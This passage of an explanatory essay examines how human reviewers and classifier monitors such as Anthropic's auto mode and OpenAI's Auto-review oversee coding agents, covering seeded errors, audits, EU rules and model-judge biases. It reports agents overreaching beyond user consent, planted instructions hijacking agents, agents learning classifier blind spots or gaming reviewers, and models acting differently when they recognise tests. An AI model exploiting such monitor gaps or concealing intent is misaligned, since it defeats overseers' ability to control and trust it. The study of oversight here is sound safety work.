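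A few seeds may not be enough. The mammograms that Evans and colleagues added to a hospital's workload were in effect seeds, but cancer remained rare and the radiologists still missed many of the added cases. They also received no immediate feedback on those cases.

Concentrated practice has worked better in the laboratory. Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues (2007), in *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks*, tried several ways to stop people from missing rare targets, and most failed. Brief retraining periods with common targets and full feedback did help. People then kept a better threshold for reporting a target when targets were rare and they received no feedback.

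This is compatible with Caruso and colleagues' finding that feedback makes people more reluctant to report rare targets, because when targets are common, people often learn from feedback that they missed one. A coding team could try the same approach before a long session, with a short practice round in which half the commands are dangerous and the software shows the right answer after each one. The team would need to test this, since reading a command differs from searching a picture.

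Seeds also measure the catch rate directly, which approval rates can't do, but the estimate for one person is rough. If a reviewer catches 30 of 50 seeds, the estimate is 60%, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. A team that pools its results gets a usable figure sooner. It should calculate the figure separately for each kind of item, because an average can hide a category in which reviewers catch almost nothing.

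The measurement is misleading if reviewers can recognise the seeds. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 professional screeners rate 600 of these composite images from their own airport. The screeners judged that 34% contained a visible flaw, such as a weapon passing through a shoe, or showed an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems were much more common when the software had placed the weapon among loose items in a tray (65%) than in a bag (8%).

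Screeners at that airport found 88% of the false threats. Suppose they found every unrealistic one because it looked fake. Their catch rate for the realistic ones would then be

(88% − 34%) / 66% = 82%.

This is probably too pessimistic, because the screeners were looking for flaws when they rated the images and may notice fewer at work. When asked for a general impression, they called only 14% of the images artificial. But a minimum score gives screeners a reason to learn what the fakes look like, and someone who searches for fakes may overlook a real weapon.

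Seeds for AI review could have the same weakness. Blatantly destructive commands are much easier to invent than subtle faults, so a team may catch most of its seeds and still miss the faults that matter. Basing seeds on past failures would make them more realistic. Seeds also have to be harmless if the reviewer approves them. Anthropic kept its seeds harmless in its experiment by changing only the text of the prompt. A team that plants a bug in code needs a reliable way to remove it afterwards.

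A model, too, may learn to recognise seeds if developers train it on reviewers' verdicts on them. The risk is more direct when the seed tests the agent itself. Mitchell and colleagues suggest giving an agent a task it can't complete, such as summarising a deleted file, to check whether it admits this. An agent that recognises the test may be honest during it but less honest in ordinary work.

### Making reviewers think before they approve

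A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people think about a decision before they can go on. One common version requires people to commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) compared such steps with simply explaining the AI's recommendation. The forcing functions reduced overreliance (accepting the AI's advice when it was wrong) significantly more than the explanations did.

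But people tended to dislike the versions that helped them most, finding them frustrating or cumbersome. The benefits were also greater for people with a high need for cognition, a psychologist's term for enjoying effortful thought. If an organisation lets reviewers choose their own interface, the people who most need the extra step may therefore switch it off.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing functions failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people with a low need for cognition. *AI Watchdog* also cites five studies, totaling 731 participants, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. An explanation may help if it makes an error easy to see, but reviewers may skim a long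 one.

The experiment by Ghosh and colleagues more closely resembles the review of agents. They gave 214 people writing tasks in which an AI produced a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, one group answered questions about assumptions hidden in the plan, a second answered questions about what would happen if a key step changed, a third answered both kinds, and a fourth answered none.

The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance most and did not increase mental effort. Asking both kinds of question seemed no better and possibly worse. Participants thought the what-if questions were more helpful, though, so a company that relied on users' opinions to choose between the two would probably have picked the less effective kind. The assumptions questions may have worked better because they made people compare the plan with what the task required, whereas people can answer a what-if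 question without doubting the plan.

Before opening the agent's changes, a developer reviewing code could write down which files the task should affect. An unexpected file would then be hard to overlook. This takes time, so it makes sense only for selected items. Answering a 30-second question on each of 1,000 prompts would take more than eight hours, while answering it on only the riskiest 50 would take 25 minutes. Asking sparingly might also slow habituation, because reviewers can start answering without thinking when a question appears every time.

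### Adding a second reviewer

A second reviewer can catch what the first one missed. If each catches 60% of faults and their misses are independent, together they catch

1 − 0.4² = 84%.

The gain is smaller if they share a blind spot, and it disappears if both miss the same faults. It can even become a loss if each relies on the other. Suppose that knowing about a second check makes both reviewers less careful, so that each catches only 35% of faults. Together they catch

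1 − 0.65² = 58%,

which is slightly worse than one careful reviewer working alone. The organisation pays for two reviews and feels safer, but more faults get through.

In *Automation Bias and Errors*, a follow-up to their flight-simulation work, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000) tested whether teamwork helped. Two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss problems that the automation had not flagged and to follow its wrong instructions. This suggests that putting a second person in front of the same screen is not enough, but it doesn't rule out a benefit from reviewers who work separately.

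The teaching hospital with the "very severe" alerts used pharmacists as a second check on doctors' overrides. The pharmacists recommended a change in 3.2% of the overrides they reviewed, and doctors accepted 79.2% of these recommendations, or about one change for every 40 reviews. The reviews may be well worth the effort if the changes prevented serious harm, but the figures don't show how many bad overrides the pharmacists missed.

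To keep the second check independent, the second reviewer should reach a verdict before learning the first one's. It also helps if the two start from different evidence, such as one reading the code and the other testing the product. Mitchell and colleagues add that a reviewer should not benefit from the work being approved, which rules out the person who started the agent and wants to finish work for the day.

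### Random audits and rotation

Random audits vary which items get a careful review, so that an agent can't predict which ones will. They work best when the team selects the items after the agent has finished, using nothing the agent can read or influence.

Suppose an agent produces 1,000 changes a week, and a team has time to review 100 of them carefully and approves the rest unread. Careful review catches 90% of the faults in the changes the team reads. Each week's changes contain 20 faults, and 10 of those are in the 100 changes that affect the database.

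| Careful reviews per week | Faults caught if 10 are in database changes | Faults caught if none are |
|---|---:|---:|
| All 100 on database changes | 9.0 | 0 |
| 100 spread at random over all changes | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 80 on database changes, 20 at random on the rest | 7.4 | 0.4 |

Focusing review on database changes, the known danger, works far better than random review as long as faults remain concentrated there. Random review is better only if fewer than a tenth of the faults are in database changes, which would make those changes no riskier than average. For honest mistakes, a team should therefore put most of its review effort where faults are common.

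If the faults start appearing outside database changes, however, a team that reviews only database changes will find nothing and may conclude that the agent has improved. The mixed policy will also catch few of these faults, but its 20 random reviews have a 33% chance of finding at least one in a week and an 87% chance over five weeks. Finding one lets the team notice the shift and change its priorities. While the original pattern holds, the mixed policy catches 1.6 fewer faults each week than reviewing only database changes.

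Rotation changes who does the review. The team described earlier catches 90% of faults in short items and 20% in long ones. A second team might have the opposite strengths. If a coin toss decides which team reviews each item, and the agent can't find out the result, the catch rate is 55% for both kinds of item, so the agent gains nothing by moving faults from one kind to the other. But if most items are short, the first team alone would catch more ordinary faults. Rotation among people with the same habits would leave the gap between short and long items unchanged.

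Moving people between tasks can also reduce fatigue. Mitchell and colleagues propose rotating reviewers between AI-assisted and unassisted versions of the same work, which would help them keep the skills they need to judge it. They also suggest enforced breaks, and shifts for long-running or high-stakes tasks. After a handover, however, the new reviewer may not know what the agent has already done.

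### Limiting what the agent can choose

Some gaps in reviewers' attention are hard to close or hide, but an organisation can still prevent the agent from directing work into them. If reviewers look less carefully at the last file in a change, as the experiment by Fregnan and colleagues suggests, the review tool can shuffle the files for each reviewer. The agent could then no longer control where a file appears, although reviewers would read no more carefully than before.

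A limit on the size of each change works similarly, though an agent may then divide its work into more requests and tire the reviewer. Limiting the kinds of command an agent can use has a clearer benefit when reviewers scrutinize one kind much less than another. Reviewers can also learn what the agent did from the software's log of actions instead of the agent's summary. Mitchell and colleagues recommend comparing the two to find where the summary differs from what the agent did.

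### Monitoring the quality of review

None of these measures will keep working unattended, so organisations need a way to notice when review gets worse. Mitchell and colleagues list several signs in their August 2026 inventory. Reviewers may spend less time on each item while approving just as many, or spend no longer on complicated items than on simple ones. They may disagree with the agent less often, stop asking for more information when the stakes rise, or miss seeded errors. A reviewer who misses a seeded error could be given a break, a different task or more training.

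Most of these signs have innocent explanations. Reviewers get faster with practice, and they should disagree less with an agent that has improved. Missed seeds are better evidence because the organisation knows the right answer. Review time and disagreement with the agent are easier to record, so the organisation can use them to decide when to test a reviewer with more seeds.

Mitchell and colleagues warn that this monitoring is workplace surveillance and that employers could reuse the data to judge performance. They also cite Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim for it. Reviewers who must spend two minutes on each item can leave it open and do something else, and those who must disagree with 5% of requests can refuse harmless ones. A reviewer can even get a good seed score by rejecting everything, unless the organisation also counts false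 alarms. Reporting results by team and using them to adjust workloads would give individuals less reason to game the measures.

One proposal in the inventory could make matters worse. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that an agent might assess its user's behaviour and adapt to reduce mental overload. Such an agent would have the information it needs to tell when a reviewer is tired. It would be safer to have a separate system monitor the reviewer and withhold the results from the agent under review.

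Most of the inventory consists of proposals drawn from research on other kinds of automation. Mitchell and colleagues argue for combining several of them. This is reasonable when each has a known weakness, but it also makes it harder to learn which ones are working. One key priority in the 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues) is research on when and how oversight shifts after agents are deployed.

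### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

European law names automation bias but requires less than many of these remedies would provide. *Article 14*, as published on the European Commission's site, covers high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. Providers must supply such a system in a way that enables overseers to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output, interpret that output correctly, disregard it and stop the system. These duties apply only "as appropriate and proportionate".

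Many people who know about a bias still show it, so awareness is a modest aim. In the flight simulations by Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, training about automation bias made people less likely to follow wrong instructions but no less likely to miss problems the automation didn't flag. Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate and doesn't mention seeded errors or workload limits.

The EU AI Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. Separate checks reduce the risk that each reviewer relies on the other. But lawmakers can waive this rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

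These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to those covered by product-safety law, such as AI safety components in regulated products. The stated reasons are that technical standards and national authorities were late. Only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's regularly updated timeline, *AI Act* (2025).

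The delay leaves time to decide what counts as evidence of effective oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) considers empirical evaluation of oversight as one way to test compliance. For example, a provider could measure how many deliberately planted errors typical overseers catch at the start and end of a normal shift. A warning about automation bias in the manual would cost much less, but it wouldn't show whether overseers catch errors.

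## Replacing the human reviewer with a model

A company can also hand routine approvals to a second model, which doesn't get tired. Anthropic made such a feature, auto mode, the default for Claude Code users on its Pro, Max and Team plans in August 2026. In October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. OpenAI offers a similar feature, Auto-review, in its coding agent Codex.

### How auto mode decides

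Claude Code first applies fixed rules. The agent can read and search files without a check because these actions change nothing. It can also edit files inside the project folder, since the user can inspect and undo those edits. Riskier actions, such as most shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier, a model that decides whether to allow or block each one.

The classifier first makes a fast yes-or-no decision, with instructions to block when in doubt. Anything it passes runs immediately. If it flags an action, it reviews the same material again, reasoning step by step, and the second decision replaces the first. The agent is told why an action was blocked and usually looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to decide.

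Anthropic gives the classifier the user's messages and the agent's actions but withholds the agent's explanations, because a persuasive explanation could lead to a bad verdict. For example, if an agent claims that the user implicitly approved a deletion, a reviewer who reads the claim may accept it. Without the claim, the reviewer must compare the command with the user's request. Anthropic also withholds the results of the agent's actions, such as the text of a web page, because an outsider may have planted instructions in them.

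When Anthropic included the explanations and results, the classifier became worse at catching overreach. A version that received only the actions missed the fewest dangerous ones, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. The chosen design also has a drawback: if an agent cancels a job by its number, for example, the classifier can't distinguish a number the agent looked up from one it invented.

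### What the tests found

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that auto mode blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overreached. Its fast first stage alone had blocked 8.5% of the ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of the overreaching ones. The slower second stage can only release actions that the first stage has flagged, so it removed nearly all the false alarms but let more overreaching actions through.

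With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so they leave out any overreach that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, one user asked the agent to clean up a pull request, which doesn't authorise overwriting the project's history. Outside researchers have since reported failures too, including in *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), which used tasks that deliberately left unclear what the user had authorised.

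In the August figures, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%) planted in the experiment with professional testers, while the testers blocked 13.6%. Auto mode's catch rate didn't fall as sessions went on. It blocked 800 dangerous commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only 6 that it had allowed.

The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, or about 5%, compared with about 15% of the commands that it blocked. The commands that got past the classifier therefore seem to have been harder for people to catch too, and using both reviewers would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

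Anthropic also had a model grade real sessions from May and June 2026 on how much harm each contained and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm, defined as damage at least as severe as deleting records from a live database, occurred without an explicit request from the user in 2.4% of auto-mode sessions and 6.3% of manually approved ones.

This comparison is weaker than it looks because it covers only sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged. If they had flagged 1,000 of 100,000 manual sessions and 3,000 of 100,000 auto-mode sessions, serious harm would have occurred in 63 manual sessions and 72 auto-mode ones. Auto mode would have had a lower rate of serious harm among flagged sessions, but slightly more cases of it. Users who choose auto mode may also give their agents different work. And if the grading model tends to misjudge consent, as the classifier does,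 it will overlook some of the harm that the classifier let through.

Anthropic was testing its own product, though outside firms did some of the work. Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions, and Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, reducing its miss rate from 12% to 7%. Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts to hijack agents with planted instructions, and none succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded on average when Anthropic's latest models ran without permission checks, so the models themselves provided most of the protection. Willison (2026) agreed that auto mode was better than constant approval prompts but wanted more independent confirmation of the results on planted instructions.

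OpenAI's figures for Auto-review are similar. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reported that Auto-review denied 90.3% of synthetic cases of overeager behaviour. Of a typical 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed within a restricted area and needed no approval. Auto-review checked the other 720 and denied 7. The agent found another way forward in 4 of those cases and stopped to ask the user in 3.

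### Biases that do not come from tiredness

A model reviewer can give the same verdict every time and still be wrong. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 language models as judges, using about 541,000 judgements. Two of them gave almost perfectly repeatable verdicts but strongly favoured answers in one position. The more biased of the two picked the same position about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for an unbiased judge. Large recent models were usually less biased.

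*PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test, also found position bias. On average, judges favoured the first answer in every language and on every criterion, including safety. The usual remedy is to ask the judge again with the order reversed and record a tie if the verdict changes. However, *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that this made three models 6.5 to 11.1 percentage points less accurate on a deliberately tricky test.

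The evidence is mixed on whether model judges favour longer answers. Norman and colleagues found almost no connection between an answer's length and the judges' verdicts. *PRIMEAPE* found that GPT-4o-mini favoured longer answers 11.3 percentage points more than people did, while some other models favoured them slightly less than people did. *Judging the Judges* found that several models preferred longer answers and that Claude preferred shorter ones.

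These studies probably disagree because they tested different things. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini always preferred an answer with an authoritative-sounding clause that added no content, but marked down obvious filler. Norman and colleagues tested the same model and found hardly any length bias. A judge can therefore favour answers that seem substantial without favouring length itself.

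Judges also favour models related to them. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) had four families of open models judge one another's answers. A judge might prefer its own family's answers because they are better, so the study compared how different judges treated the same family's answers. Judges from that family gave it 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support than other judges did. Familiarity may be part of the reason, since judges found text from their own family easier to predict.

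A model can be especially lenient towards work it has just done. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate actions in a fresh conversation or in the one where the action appeared. The models often rated the same action as safer or more correct in the original conversation. In one setting, reviewing there made a model five times as likely to approve a code change that planted instructions had led it to write. Simply telling a model that it had written something had little effect, so reviewing in a fresh conversation should remove much of the bias.

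AI coding products often review code they wrote themselves. In *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026) found 248,641 agent-written pull requests with at least one AI review. In 208,145 of them (84%), the product that wrote the code also reviewed it. The count doesn't show how many of those reviews took place in a fresh conversation.

An agent can exploit only some of these biases. It normally can't choose the order in which a judge reads two answers, or which model family the judge belongs to. But it does control how thorough its own writing looks, and a model that learns in training what the judge rewards can exploit that. Auto mode is less exposed because it judges one action at a time and never receives the agent's prose. Replacing the person with a model removes the predictable patterns that come from fatigue and repetition, but adds persistent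 ones that depend on the content being judged.

### One blind spot in every deployment

Human reviewers have different weaknesses, while auto-mode users all rely on much the same classifier. One correction to the classifier therefore improves review for everyone. Anthropic could strengthen it after Apollo's attacks, but has no comparable way to make all its users more attentive.

The drawback is that a fault in the classifier also affects everybody. In the earlier example of 1,000 dangerous attempts on different users, about 136 users refused, and the company could find those refusals if it looked. If a classifier always allows that kind of action, the company will have no refusals to find.

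A good average catch rate can hide such a gap, as it can with the human review teams described earlier. Suppose a classifier always catches eight of nine equally common kinds of dangerous action and never catches the ninth. It catches 89% of dangerous actions overall, but an agent that uses only the ninth kind is never caught. Real classifiers are less extreme, since their verdicts also depend on the rest of the session and on each organisation's settings.

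If developers train an agent with a classifier running and reward it for finishing tasks, the agent can learn to favour dangerous actions that the classifier misses. Each block during a session also gives the agent information about what the classifier rejects. Claude Code instructs the agent not to work around a block. OpenAI monitors for attempts to game its reviewer and stops the agent after repeated denials.

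A single error in an automated safeguard can repeat across a whole system and go unnoticed for a long time. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that one setting disabled Anthropic's filters on the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models, for eleven months and about 133 million exchanges. The same setting turned off logging, so there was no record of what the filters would have caught. Anthropic later searched the transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse. The case is only partly comparable to a model reviewing agents' actions, because these filters check conversations and were switched off rather than fooled.

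Adding more models helps less than their number suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how much independent evidence a panel of judges provides with the formula

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ),

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Their panel of ten open-model judges had a correlation of 0.206, so it was worth

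10 / (1 + 9 × 0.206) = 3.5 independent judges.

Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were 91% to 93% accurate, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as expected by chance. If two such models each misjudge 8% of cases, independent errors would coincide in 0.64% of cases. At 7.7 times that rate, they coincide in about 5%, so the second model catches only about 3 of every 8 errors the first one makes.

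Earlier research found the same pattern. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reported that models make more similar errors when they are more accurate or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors become more similar as capability rises. Using a different type of model may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and models built specifically to make decisions tended to be wrong on the same cases.

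Hossain and colleagues got more independent evidence by mixing leading models with weaker open ones, which raised the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8. But on one benchmark, the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone. A company that chose its panel by average accuracy would pick the three leading models, even though they share more of their blind spots.

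### What remains for people

When a model replaces the human reviewer, people still have to set the rules. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, an organisation can list the code repositories and web domains it trusts, and add rules that always block an action or always ask the user. These rules apply before the classifier runs. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that engineers at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, block the most dangerous commands outright.

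People can still take shortcuts when a model replaces the human reviewer. Someone annoyed by a block may add a whole domain to the trusted list and never look at it again, much as users write standing "allow" rules to avoid prompts. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of users inside OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with "python".

People also judge the cases the model can't settle. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 actions are dangerous. At the March rates, the classifier would block about 8 of them, along with about 40 harmless actions. A person who reviewed every block would make about 48 decisions instead of 10,000, but five out of six blocks would be false alarms, and doctors override most of their warnings under similar conditions. Auto mode spares users most of these decisions by having the agent try something else first. By the time a request reaches the user,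 though, the agent has been stopped several times, and the user may just want it to continue.

The agent should also wait for the answer. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that if the agent keeps working in the meantime, a refusal may arrive after later steps have taken effect.

The third job is auditing the classifier. Checking blocked actions reveals only false alarms, so an auditor must also check allowed actions to find misses. This is slow because, at the same rates, fewer than 2 in 10,000 allowed actions are dangerous, and a random sample of 1,000 has only about a 16% chance of containing one. Seeded errors would measure the miss rate much faster. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* also recommends that audits include the kinds of cases where the monitor is expected to fail, and that organisations record which version produced each verdict, because an update can change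 which cases reach people.

Auditors can also fall into automation bias. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) asked 410 people to label the themes in quotations from community discussions. Those who saw labels suggested by a language model worked no faster, but they felt more confident and often adopted the suggestions. When the researchers graded the model against these people's labels, its measured accuracy rose because people had partly copied the answers they were supposed to check. The labels were subjective, and people may copy less when there is a clear right answer, but whether a user consented to an action is often a matter of interpretation too.

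Like any second reviewer, an auditor should reach a verdict before seeing the classifier's. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026) proposes a division of labour that also guards against rubber-stamping, in which people decide what matters and the model applies their criteria to many cases.

### Which actions a person should still approve

The case for automated review is strongest when the alternative is no review. Many Claude Code users had already turned off prompts or allowed whole classes of commands. For them, a classifier that misses 17% of overreaching actions replaces a system that misses nearly all of them. Automated review can also handle workloads that few people could review carefully, such as the 720 requests in OpenAI's Auto-review example.

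The case for keeping human reviewers is that they know things the classifier doesn't. Its most common mistake in March was misjudging consent, and an attentive user knows what they meant. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* adds that the classifier may allow a risky action because it lacks information about the user's systems. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves. OpenAI cautions that Auto-review offers no guarantees and doesn't protect against a model that strategically hides its intentions, since such a model could make a harmful request look harmless.

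A person adds protection only by catching what the classifier misses. If the classifier lets 11 of every 100 dangerous actions through and a person catches 5% of those, as the testers did, 10.4 still get through. If the person catches 60%, only 4.4 do. If a person reviewed every action after the classifier, the result would probably be closer to 10.4, because the classifier would already have removed most of the dangerous actions and the person would be searching for even rarer ones among the same large number of requests.

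It makes more sense to reserve human approval for a small set of actions that would be very hard or impossible to undo, chosen in advance by their consequences rather than by the classifier's suspicion score. The reviewer would then have time to check what each action would do, and the agent couldn't avoid human review just by making an action look routine. This works only if the rules identify those actions by their effects, because an agent can often get the same result with a different command.
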